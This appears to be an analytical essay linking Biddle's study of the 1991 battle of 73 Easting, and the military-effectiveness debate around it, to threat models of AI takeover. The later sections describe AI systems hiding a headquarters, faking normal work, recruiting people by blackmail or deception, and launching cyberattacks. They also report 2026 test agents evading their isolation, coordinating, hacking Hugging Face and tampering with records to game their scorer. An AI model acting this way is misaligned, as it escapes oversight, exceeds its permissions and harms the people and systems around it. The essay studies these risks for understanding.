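Biddle describes three Iraqi errors. The first was how the Guard prepared its defences. Western armies dig tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Guard left its vehicles on the surface and heaped sand into berms around them. The berms were the only features on a flat plain, so they revealed the Iraqi positions from thousands of metres away. The sand did not stop tank rounds, and the regiment's crews routinely fired at every berm they saw. The Guard had also laid no systematic minefields and dug no ditches to slow an attacker.

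The Guard was also bad at coordinating its tanks, infantry and artillery. Its gunners could not adjust their fire onto moving targets, or even concentrate it on fixed points as the Americans drove past them. After dark, an Iraqi force bravely counterattacked the northernmost American troop, but it had not scouted the American positions and had hardly any artillery fire to cover its advance.

Finally, the Iraqis had no warning. They had put observation posts in front of their main line, and a one-word radio message would have alerted it. Commanders can also agree in advance to treat silence as an alarm, so that the loss of a post still warns the main line. But the Americans apparently destroyed the posts before anyone sent a message, and the local commander did not react to the silence. A captured Iraqi lieutenant said that he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew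 off. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

Coalition air power made this surprise much worse. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews knew that aircraft were targeting their vehicles, so many crews stayed outside them. When the first American shells landed, some mistook the attack for another air raid and ran to their shelters. Dozens of their vehicles were burning before they realised their mistake. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty. Biddle suggests that this indirect effect of air power may have mattered as much as the damage from the bombs.

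### Refighting the battle on a computer

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reconstructed 73 Easting with the Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The team surveyed the battlefield soon after the fighting, interviewed participants and traced what each vehicle had done minute by minute. Analysts then refought the battle in Janus, an Army simulation that follows every weapon separately and includes an element of chance. Biddle reports eight runs, which differ only in these conditions:

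| Run | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US thermal sights | Coalition air supremacy | US formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Poor | None | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 2 |
| A | Good | Adequate | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| B | Good | None | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 5 |
| C | Poor | Adequate | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | About 2 |
| D | Poor | Adequate | No | Yes | Concentrated | 39 |
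| E | Poor | None | No | Yes | Concentrated | 16 |
| F | Poor | None | No | No | Concentrated | 40 |
| G | Poor | None | Yes | Yes | Strung out | More than 25 |

"Poor" positions are the berms used in the real battle. In a "good" position, the tank sits entirely below ground at the bottom of a ramp while its commander looks out of the hatch. When the commander sees a target, the tank drives up the ramp until only its turret shows. "Adequate" warning means working observation posts report the Americans' approach. The simulation models air supremacy by putting more of the crews outside their vehicles if the attack surprises them. In run G's strung-out formation, the regiment advances in nine small groups three kilometres apart.

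Janus also models every crew as performing to American standards unless an analyst enters a specific error, so even in the base case the simulated Iraqis shoot and maintain their vehicles far better than the real ones did. They still destroy only two American vehicles, close to the one destroyed in the real battle.

In run A the Iraqis correct both errors, and American losses rise to more than 70 per cent of the force, while Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30. The Americans still have their thermal sights, which gave them a potential range advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the sandstorm. But they can't use that advantage, because the Iraqi tanks stay below ground until their own crews can see the Americans through the dust. By then both sides are close enough to hit each other.

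### Why the errors cost so much together

In the simulation, correcting only the Iraqi positions raises American losses from 2 to 5, and correcting only the warning leaves them at about 2. Correcting both raises them to almost 50, far more than the 5 or so that adding the two effects would give. Either mistake alone was enough to keep American losses low, because warning did little for Iraqis who were still visible, and digging in well did little for those caught unready.

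The effects of the attacker's technology and the defender's errors come closer to multiplying than adding, much as the chances of finding and hitting a target do. Better sights help an attacker find a larger share of the exposed tanks. Doubling that share achieves almost nothing if the defender has left almost no tanks exposed, but the same sights can let the attacker destroy a brigade if every tank is sitting in the open behind a pile of sand.

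Runs C, D and E show that the value of the thermal sights also depends on surprise. When the Iraqis made both errors, the Americans lost about 14 more vehicles without the sights than with them. When the Iraqis had warning but poor positions, the Americans lost about 37 more without the sights, because they could no longer rely on catching crews outside their tanks.

The attacker's skill matters for a similar reason. In run G, the Iraqis make both errors and the Americans have all their technology, but American losses still rise more than tenfold. Each small American group destroys some Iraqi vehicles at long range, but too few to stop the survivors from shooting back as the group approaches.

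Biddle concludes from these results and the history of the war that advanced technology makes mistakes more damaging. Against soldiers on foot, whose light machine guns were effective to less than 100 metres, a defender in a badly prepared position might lose some men and ground. Tanks that could hit targets at 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight made the same mistake more damaging, and the M1A1, which could hit with its first shot at 3,000 metres by day or night, made it worse still. In the simulation, an Iraqi brigade that made both mistakes destroyed 40 American vehicles when the attackers had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, and 2 when they had both.

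Biddle compares technology to a wedge that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. It makes wars between them more one-sided but changes a war between two skilled armies much less. He therefore expected the results of future wars to vary more widely, and did not expect quick victories with few losses to become normal. He also advised the United States against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

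This means that a good enough defence can cancel much of an opponent's advantage in sensors, but a defender who corrects most of his mistakes may gain very little until he corrects the last one. In each of runs B and C, the Iraqis fought to American standards in every respect but one, and the Americans still annihilated them. Biddle says the Iraqis would have needed a "virtually error-free" defence to avoid disaster, and suspects that skills as poor as theirs are more common than some people assume.

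The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) uses Biddle's analysis to argue that the human factor will matter more as armies adopt AI and autonomous weapons. That follows if skill has to come from people. But if an AI system could handle forces well, advanced technology would increase its advantage over less skilled opponents.

### What one simulated battle cannot show

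The table has five conditions with two settings each, and Biddle reports eight of the 32 possible combinations. In Run A, a good Iraqi defence caused heavy American losses. But no run sets a good defence against Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy, so we can't tell how much the technology still helped. Perhaps the Americans would have lost every vehicle without it.

The simulated units also followed the routes of the real battle in every run, apart from the delays in run G. McMaster told Biddle that his plan would have been the same under the changed conditions. But the regiment's orders were only to find and hold the enemy, so a sensible commander might well have stopped and called for artillery after losing ten vehicles. The figure of almost 50 therefore probably overstates American losses against a skilled defence.

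Biddle's most striking number also depends on the type of pit the Iraqi tanks were in. When the Army ran its own simulations with better Iraqi positions, American losses rose much less than in his. Biddle explains that the Army had assumed simple pits, which cover the hull but leave the turret exposed all the time, while he had assumed deeper pits with ramps. This fits his argument that partial improvement achieves little, but it also means that his number requires every crew to have dug and used a fairly elaborate position correctly.

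The sandstorm also probably widened the technological gap that afternoon, because it blocked the Iraqis' ordinary sights but not the Americans' thermal ones. Janus simulated tanks fighting tanks on flat ground, so its results don't show what would happen in a city or a forest, or if the attacker could see into the holes from above.

In one of the 1997 replies to the article, Thomas Keaney objected that 73 Easting was an unusual battle. Biddle answered that it involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force, and that the other battles against that force went much the same way. At Objective Norfolk, for example, two American battalions destroyed more than 100 armoured vehicles and lost two Bradleys. This is a fair reason to treat 73 Easting as typical of the fighting against the Guard, but it doesn't support the findings from the simulated changes,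 which nobody tried anywhere else in the war.

### The 1997 exchange

Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed. By Biddle's account, Press thought that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have been enough. To show that skill was enough, he cited the fighting near the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, where lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. His evidence for technology was the battle of Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fired on M1A1s at close range and still lost badly. He concluded that the M1A1's armour made it nearly invulnerable, however skilled its opponents might be.

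Biddle has good answers on both battles. At Burqan the Marines were mostly defending, or striking Iraqis who were on the move, and defenders have often driven off attacks with very few losses. The 1991 result was remarkable because the coalition repeatedly attacked prepared positions and still lost almost nobody. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored between four and 11 hits. The shooting was so bad that the battle is weak evidence of how M1A1s would do against a skilled enemy. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour. Skilled tank crews look for such shots, and a study of American Sherman tanks in the Second World War found that 70 per cent of hits from German guns had struck the sides or rear.

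Biddle's main reply is that Press changed the question. Press was explaining a one-sided victory, and counted the Six-Day War as another example. Biddle wanted to know why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in that war. Biddle wins the argument on that question, because an explanation that includes nothing new in 1991 can't account for an unprecedented result.

Press's question is more relevant to AI takeover, though, because an AI system trying to overpower people would not have to keep its losses to a record low, especially if most of them were machines. Biddle says that nobody was surprised when the coalition won. Rochlin and Demchak (1991), in *Lessons of the Gulf War*, judged soon after the fighting that the United States would probably have prevailed even with fewer and less advanced weapons. Run A is consistent with their judgment, because even if the regiment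 had lost 50 vehicles, a full American division would still have been coming up behind it. Biddle doubts that the division would have found the Iraqis helpless, but his argument is about how many Americans would have died, not who would have won.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave an explanation much closer to the claim about information. They credited the result to "situation awareness", meaning knowing what is happening on the battlefield, and to friction, the strategist Clausewitz's word for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. In their view, air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqis before the ground war began. They also objected that Biddle left out air power and based his theory almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle.

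The complaint about the simulation isn't quite fair. The simulation takes up about eight of the article's forty pages, and Biddle used it to test a theory he had already drawn from other evidence. That theory treats air supremacy as an important part of the coalition's technology. He also points out that, despite the bombing, the Iraqis could still see and move well enough to put about five divisions in VII Corps's path after the ground war had started. Bombing hadn't made them incompetent either, since they had been nearly as clumsy in their war with Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

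Mahnken and Watts illustrated their theory with Burqan and the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji. Biddle points out that in both battles the Iraqis surprised the coalition and then lost heavily. These are odd examples, since the side that knew less at the start won. The coalition may still have known more overall, but Mahnken and Watts gave no way to measure situation awareness, so nobody could check.

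More of their idea is right than this exchange suggests. Two of the three Iraqi errors affected what each side knew. The berms showed the Americans where the Iraqis were, and the silent observation posts left the Iraqis unaware that the Americans were coming. In run A the Americans kept all their sensors but lost most of their information advantage, because the Iraqis hid and got a warning. Skill therefore helped determine which side was better informed, as well as helping that side use what it knew. Biddle comes close to this view when he describes accurate perception of the battlefield as a result of combining skilled people with the right equipment.

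The coalition's information advantage also depended on the six months that Iraq allowed it before the war, which Rochlin and Demchak describe as a huge and undisturbed rehearsal. Technicians tested and repaired the network of satellites, aircraft and command posts. Programmers loaded maps of the terrain into cruise missiles. The Army took spare parts and specialists from its units in Germany and the United States. Some helicopter pilots had crashed while flying low over the flat desert in night-vision goggles, and the pilots had time to work out safer methods.

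The network still made mistakes. Satellites misidentified a flight of American B-52 bombers as a barrage of Iraqi missiles, and radar aircraft crews had to stop allied fighters from attacking their own returning bombers. Rochlin and Demchak worried that a force so dependent on its links, however well it fought with them intact, would fight badly once an enemy cut a few. The war did not test this, because Iraq barely tried to cut any.

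## The case that an AI could win without an information advantage

An AI system might overpower people without fighting the kind of desert battle that Biddle and his critics argued about. Writers on AI risk have suggested that AI systems could outnumber people, recruit some of them, break into their computers, spread disease, or accept authority that people give them. If one of these routes works, people could lose even if they hid all their tanks perfectly.

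### An argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known argument of this kind, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He set aside why AI systems might attack people and asked only whether they would win. He assumed a system that could do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer at home, whereas Bostrom had imagined one far cleverer than any human.

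Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training a human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, the two groups Karnofsky compared them with.

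He expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers with it, and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thought there could soon be billions of them.

Karnofsky thought that people's ability to switch off the computers would make a takeover harder but wouldn't prevent it, because the AIs could set up an "AI headquarters" where they could safely run servers and build machines. Human allies might rent the property so that it looked like an ordinary business, or the AIs might stay on their developer's servers and fake the signs of normal work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

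The figure of 300 million is a historical estimate that depends heavily on Karnofsky's assumptions, including that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running each copy took as much as before, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies. The owner could run more by renting other computers, and needing less computing for training would also let more people build such a system.

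It's harder to answer the objection that 300 million remote workers would still have to turn money into factories and factories into weapons while people controlled the electricity. Karnofsky's answer is that the AIs would hide, as in Bostrom's scenario, at least until their headquarters was strong enough to defend itself. They would also have a huge lead in computation because there would be so many of them. His argument therefore still depends partly on superior information, though not on superhuman intelligence.

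### Whether the copies would work together

Outnumbering an opponent is of little use to a group that doesn't coordinate. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons ruled almost 300 million people in India, many of whom worked or fought for the British. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The evaluation group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week,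 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of these on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

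This is good evidence against the view that separate AI systems would be unable or unwilling to cooperate. It's weaker evidence that they would unite against humanity, because these agents had an unusually strong reason to help each other. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, they were all looking for a way to pass anyway, and a trick that worked for one would work for the rest. Agents working for rival companies might have no such shared interest. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their efforts to tamper with records were mostly aimed at the automatic scorer.

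Karnofsky had also predicted that scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour wouldn't make the world stop using AI. The prediction has held so far. Less than five months after the attack, a British government institute reported tests of two newer and much more capable OpenAI models.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the attack, concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios lists what AI would have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Two of these five abilities are about keeping people uninformed, and none is about seeing more than they do.

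### Recruiting people

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need people to rent buildings for them. He mentions that they could get help through manipulation, deception, blackmail, threats, and honest promises to treat allies well once the AIs are in charge. Kokotajlo thought persuasion and politics were the most likely route to a takeover.

These methods need different amounts of information. A blackmailer needs a secret, and a system that could read millions of private messages would find many. A swindler has to know what the victim hopes for. But an employer only has to pay, so an AI with money could hire drivers, lawyers and engineers through a company, and most of them would probably never ask who owned it.

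There is little good evidence on how well AI can do this. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that AI is making scams cheaper and more convincing across languages. In one case, months of coordinated messages and lessons about AI drew a British victim into a fake investment platform, where they lost hundreds of thousands of pounds. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and although this scam used AI as bait, AI didn't necessarily do the persuading. But the case shows that months of patient effort can work, and an AI system could put that effort into thousands of people at once, while a human swindler can manage only a few.

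Recruits can talk, though, which makes a large conspiracy hard to keep secret. If each recruit has only a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, and they decide independently, a group of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. An AI could get around this by recruiting people who don't know what they are part of. That would work for renting servers or moving money, but less well for building an army, since people who assemble thousands of armed drones are likely to wonder what the drones are for. An AI could plausibly use persuasion to get money, computers and perhaps the help of a few officials, but it is doubtful that it could get enough force this way to hold off a government.

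An AI might not need its own armed force if it could persuade the people who command one. Its success would then depend a lot on how well it understood those few people, so better information about them would help a great deal.

### Cyberattack

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to know about a weakness the owner hasn't fixed, so cyberattack depends on information more directly than the other routes do. But the attacker may need to know only one thing about one machine, which is very different from knowing where a whole army is.

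The agents that attacked Hugging Face were badly informed about their own situation. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the right answers to their test, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers and disqualify them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the answers would have been accepted. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. Hundreds of agents took part, and they were persistent and good at hacking, which was enough to do harm even though they misunderstood their situation.

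Ordinary attackers have been using AI in similarly unsubtle ways. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

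The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find on a once unimaginable scale. As with the Iraqi errors in the Gulf War, the attacker's better technology makes old mistakes more damaging.

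A test published a week after the November finding suggests that good practice may not be enough against the strongest models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a practice network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, by routes the institute hadn't intended. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

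The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public couldn't expect the same results. This offers little reassurance about a takeover, in which the model itself would be the attacker. In April, the best result had been a model completing an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) accordingly told all organisations that the risk had changed. The November finding and the December test can both be right, because the first described what typical attackers were doing with cheap tools and the second measured what the best models can do.

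The best reason to doubt that cyberattack alone could bring about a takeover is that breaking into computers doesn't give lasting control of what they run. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, but staff moved cargo by hand while the company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Defenders can use AI too. Horne said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, although another NCSC official, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. But NotPetya didn't adapt to Maersk's repairs, and the rest of the world was still working. An AI system that kept attacking everywhere at once would be much harder to recover from. It could do enormous damage, but to rule, it would still need people or machines that obeyed it.

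### Biological weapons

In a 2025 study, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer summarised the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. It then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

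Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team considered disease a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves.

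Superior information would matter most at that last stage. An AI could spread a disease without knowing where each person is, but to kill everyone it would also have to find isolated survivors, such as a few thousand people hiding on remote islands or in mountain valleys.

An AI that wanted control wouldn't need to cause human extinction. Survivors scattered across a ruined world could do little to stop a system that had its own factories and power stations. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. An AI might also threaten to release a pathogen, and would then only need to convince governments that it could. But everyone would then know that the AI was hostile, and they might try to shut it down at once.

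Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The last requirement is also the biggest difficulty with the biological route to a takeover. AI needs electricity and chips, and people run the power stations and chip factories. A system that killed those people before robots could do their jobs would soon stop working, and by the time it had such robots, it might have easier ways to win.

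In August 2026, the researcher who led a later RAND report on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### Authority that people hand over

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, so businesses have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers who will obey orders. The hardliners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops refused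 to storm the Russian parliament, an order that armed robots might have carried out.

If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens. Companies that insist on human supervision lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. For a while people might not notice much, because they could grow richer while their share of economic power shrank. Later they might be unable to compete with AI systems for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if each system did what its designers intended.

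An AI's superior processing would still matter here, but mostly as a reason to use it. A company might let a model choose its suppliers because the model chooses better than the staff, or because it is almost as good and costs a hundredth as much. The model doesn't have to outwit anyone or hide anything in either case.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed around. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

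Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies which profit from replacing people would spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while they still worked, so a democracy can give up a useful technology. But Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours, and a country that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might lose much more. Even huge protests might fail if people waited until AI ran the police and the army.

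Gradual loss of human influence may not strictly count as an AI takeover, since it can happen without any system seeking control, but it would make a deliberate takeover much easier. Karnofsky expected people to build huge numbers of AIs for profit and let them operate robots, and perhaps weapons. AIs in that position could use the machines they already operated instead of having to find a hidden army.

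### Which threat models depend on information

If people could see everything AI systems were doing as it happened, Karnofsky's secret headquarters would probably fail, because somebody could cut the power while it was still small. A plot to make a pathogen would be similarly vulnerable, as would one that relied on recruits who didn't know what they were working for. These threat models depend on people having a poor view of what AI systems are doing, though they don't require the AI to be unusually well informed.

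Without an information advantage, AI systems could still gain authority in much the same way, since people would be handing it over openly through contracts, budgets and laws. An uprising by systems that already ran most weapons and factories might also succeed, because people who saw it coming might have no means left to stop it. Defenders who watched a cyberattack in progress could disconnect the machines under attack, but they might not be able to repair every weakness in time.

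Aschenbrenner's disarming strike on nuclear forces is the threat model that depends most on the AI's ability to find its targets. Evidence that hiding is easier than finding would count heavily against it, and against an AI's chances of hunting down the survivors of a pandemic. The same evidence would weaken the other threat models much less, and it might even make a secret headquarters more plausible, because an AI could hide too.

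Even people with complete access to an AI's records might not be well informed. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand transcripts of the July agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on other AI agents for much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

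## Whether the Gulf War finding holds in other wars, 1914 to 2003

The Gulf War alone can't show whether skill generally determines what technology achieves. In *Military Power*, Biddle extended the argument to land warfare since 1900. By 1914, he argues, firepower had made it suicidal to move large bodies of troops in the open. By 1918 armies had learned to keep most of their men out of the enemy's sight and fire, using a method Biddle calls the modern system. Armies that mastered it have coped with each new generation of weapons since.

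### How the modern system works

The simplest parts concern how soldiers use ground. Cover, such as a ditch, stops bullets, while concealment, such as a hedge, only blocks the view. Dispersion protects troops against area fire, which is shooting into an area where a target may be. A shell that kills everyone within ten metres would kill about 79 soldiers if they stood two metres apart in every direction, but about three if they stood ten metres apart.

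Attackers eventually have to leave cover, and suppression lets them do so. Some fire at the defenders, mainly to make them duck, while the others run. A five-second rush barely gives a defender time to look up, find a target and aim. Cover rarely lies in a straight line, so a battalion can't use it while advancing in formation. It has to split into small groups whose leaders choose their own routes, which is what Biddle means by small-unit manoeuvre.

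Combined arms means using different weapons together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. A tank can destroy a machine-gun post that would stop infantry, but its crew sees badly and may drive past a man with a rocket launcher. Infantry can find that man. Artillery can force both kinds of defender to take cover, but it can't occupy the ground afterwards.

Generals also need depth and reserves. A defender with depth spreads his positions over several miles and puts only a few men at the front. An attacker who breaks through the first line is still inside the defended area, with tired troops who may have outrun their own artillery. Meanwhile, the defender's reserves have time to reach the threatened place. The attacker thins out most of his own front to mass troops on a short stretch of it.

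The methods depend on each other. Troops who disperse but can't suppress the enemy get pinned down, and a deep defence without reserves only delays defeat. This fits the simulations of 73 Easting, in which correcting one Iraqi error achieved very little.

Nobody designed the system in advance. Between 1914 and 1918, the French, German and British armies all had to find a way across ground that machine guns and artillery controlled. Philpott and Boff's *Introduction* to five studies of how armies adapted during those years describes all three changing quickly but differently, because their military cultures differed.

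The methods have been in print for a century, but many armies still can't carry them out. They require long and expensive training, and sergeants and lieutenants who can make decisions without asking their superiors. A ruler who fears a coup may not want such people in his army, or may not want his units to practise working together. Defending in depth is also politically difficult, because it means letting the enemy take some of the country before the main fight begins. Biddle expects new weapons to put armies that can't do all this even further behind.

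### Operation Michael and Operation Goodwood

Biddle tested the theory on two battles in which a prediction based on numbers and technology would have been wrong. The first was Operation Michael, the German offensive against the British in northern France that began on 21 March 1918. The Germans had only a handful of tanks. They outnumbered the British by more than two to one in the sector, but earlier attackers had failed with a similar advantage. Someone who looked only at numbers and equipment would have expected another stalemate.

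In spring 1918 the Germans advanced about 40 miles in two weeks, whereas the British and French had needed four and a half months to gain about six miles on the Somme in 1916. The German artillery fired for about five hours, compared with a week before the Somme, so the British had little time to bring up reserves. Small groups of German infantry then worked their way past the strongpoints. The British had officially adopted defence in depth, but they had not finished their rear positions and kept too many men near the front, where the bombardment hit them.

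Thick fog on the first morning also helped the Germans by hiding them from British machine-gunners, which makes the battle weaker evidence for Biddle's argument about skill. The advance stopped short of Amiens and did not win the war, and Germany had lost about 240,000 men it could not replace.

Goodwood, a British attack near Caen on 18 July 1944, had the opposite result. Three armoured divisions with more than a thousand tanks attacked after about 2,000 bombers had struck the German defences. The Germans had fewer than 400 tanks and assault guns. The British gained some seven miles in about two days and lost more than 400 tanks, many of them repairable.

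The German defence was about ten miles deep, with guns at the rear on a ridge overlooking the British route. The bombing stunned or killed many of the forward defenders but left much of the rear intact. British tanks then drove through a narrow corridor with too few infantry beside them and moved beyond the range of most of their artillery. British superiority in the air and in tanks did not make up for these problems.

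Historians still argue about whether General Montgomery wanted a breakthrough at Goodwood or mainly wanted to keep German tanks away from the Americans, who broke out further west a week later. The battle was less of a failure if he mainly wanted to keep the German tanks away. His aim matters more for judging Montgomery than for Biddle's argument, which is about why the British tanks stopped where they did.

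### Tests on many battles

Biddle chose the two battles himself, and two cases can't establish a general rule, so he also tested his theory statistically. The databases list troops, weapons and losses, but not whether soldiers used cover, so he had to test consequences of the theory instead. If deadlier weapons do increasing harm to unskilled armies but not to skilled ones, loss-exchange ratios should have varied more widely as the century went on. And if skill matters more than equipment, having newer weapons than the enemy should explain little of the results. Biddle found that the data fitted these expectations better than those of theories based on numbers or technology. He also found that the usual measures of national power predicted military results no better than a coin toss.

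This evidence is fairly indirect. Ratios could have spread apart for other reasons, for instance because rich states fought poor ones more often after 1945. The main database, which the US Army commissioned, also covers the century's wars unevenly. After cleaning, it contains 381 battles from only 18 of the 46 interstate wars. Of those battles, 85 per cent involve the United States, Israel or Germany, and only one is from Vietnam.

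*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations for victory in wars between states, and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. That is hard to reconcile with the coin toss result. One reason may be that winning a war and fighting efficiently are different things. The Soviet Union beat Finland in 1940 while suffering more than five casualties for each one it inflicted, but in a list of winners its victory looks much like the coalition's in 1991. The paper also found that the supposed tendency of democracies to win depended on whether Israel counted as a Western democracy, which suggests how easily one country can change results in this field.

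In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), Michael Beckley used the Army's battle data to test whether income per head explained loss-exchange ratios better than the political and cultural traits other scholars had emphasised, including democracy, Western culture and relations between soldiers and governments. He found that richer countries consistently fought better. Once he accounted for income, most of the apparent effect of the other traits shrank or disappeared.

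Beckley's result is evidence against the view that skill is independent of material resources. But it doesn't show that equipment matters more than skill, because income per head reflects both. A rich country can buy better tanks, and it can also afford to educate its recruits, pay for fuel and ammunition to train with, and keep experienced sergeants. The result does suggest that poor armies can't catch up simply by reading the right manuals.

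Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tried to measure the modern system more directly in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They coded how far each side used the system's methods in the decisive battles of past wars and compared that with who won. Armies that used more of the system won more often. This finding is closer to Biddle's claim than any of his own statistics are.

The weakness lies in the choice of battles and the measure of outcome. A researcher can identify a war's decisive battles only by knowing how the war ended, and those battles may not be typical of the rest. Recording only victory or defeat also leaves out how hard the victory was to win. In 1979 China took the Vietnamese town of Lang Son, which counts as a victory, but the Vietnamese had fought so well that the Chinese did not go on to Hanoi.

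### Measuring skill without looking at the result

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published several reviews of *Military Power* in June 2005, with a reply from Biddle. In *Evolution or Revolution*, Horowitz and Rosen (2005) praised his command of the technical literature and his effort to make it accessible. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked whether Biddle had a theory of battle or a theory of war. American forces won most of their battles in Vietnam, for example, but the United States failed to save its ally.

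Biddle had answered part of this by limiting the book's claims to how armies take and hold territory in fairly intense land wars. He accepted that a weak but determined state can defeat a strong one that cares less. The limit matters for arguments about AI takeover because it excludes guerrilla war, sabotage and nuclear weapons.

The objection that worries researchers most is circularity. Suppose a historian reads that an army's infantry and tanks arrived together and overran the enemy. The historian might call that army skilled. If the same infantry, with the same training, had arrived ten minutes late and the attack had failed, the historian might have called it clumsy. A theory that uses skill to explain results will always pass a test based on such judgements, because the results have already influenced the measure of skill.

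According to the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies combat data, many combat modellers leave force employment out or treat it as a constant because they think nobody can measure its effects. Biddle conceded that predictions based on it had a "poor" record too. If analysts can recognise skill only after a war, the theory can explain past wars but is of little use in deciding whether to start a new one.

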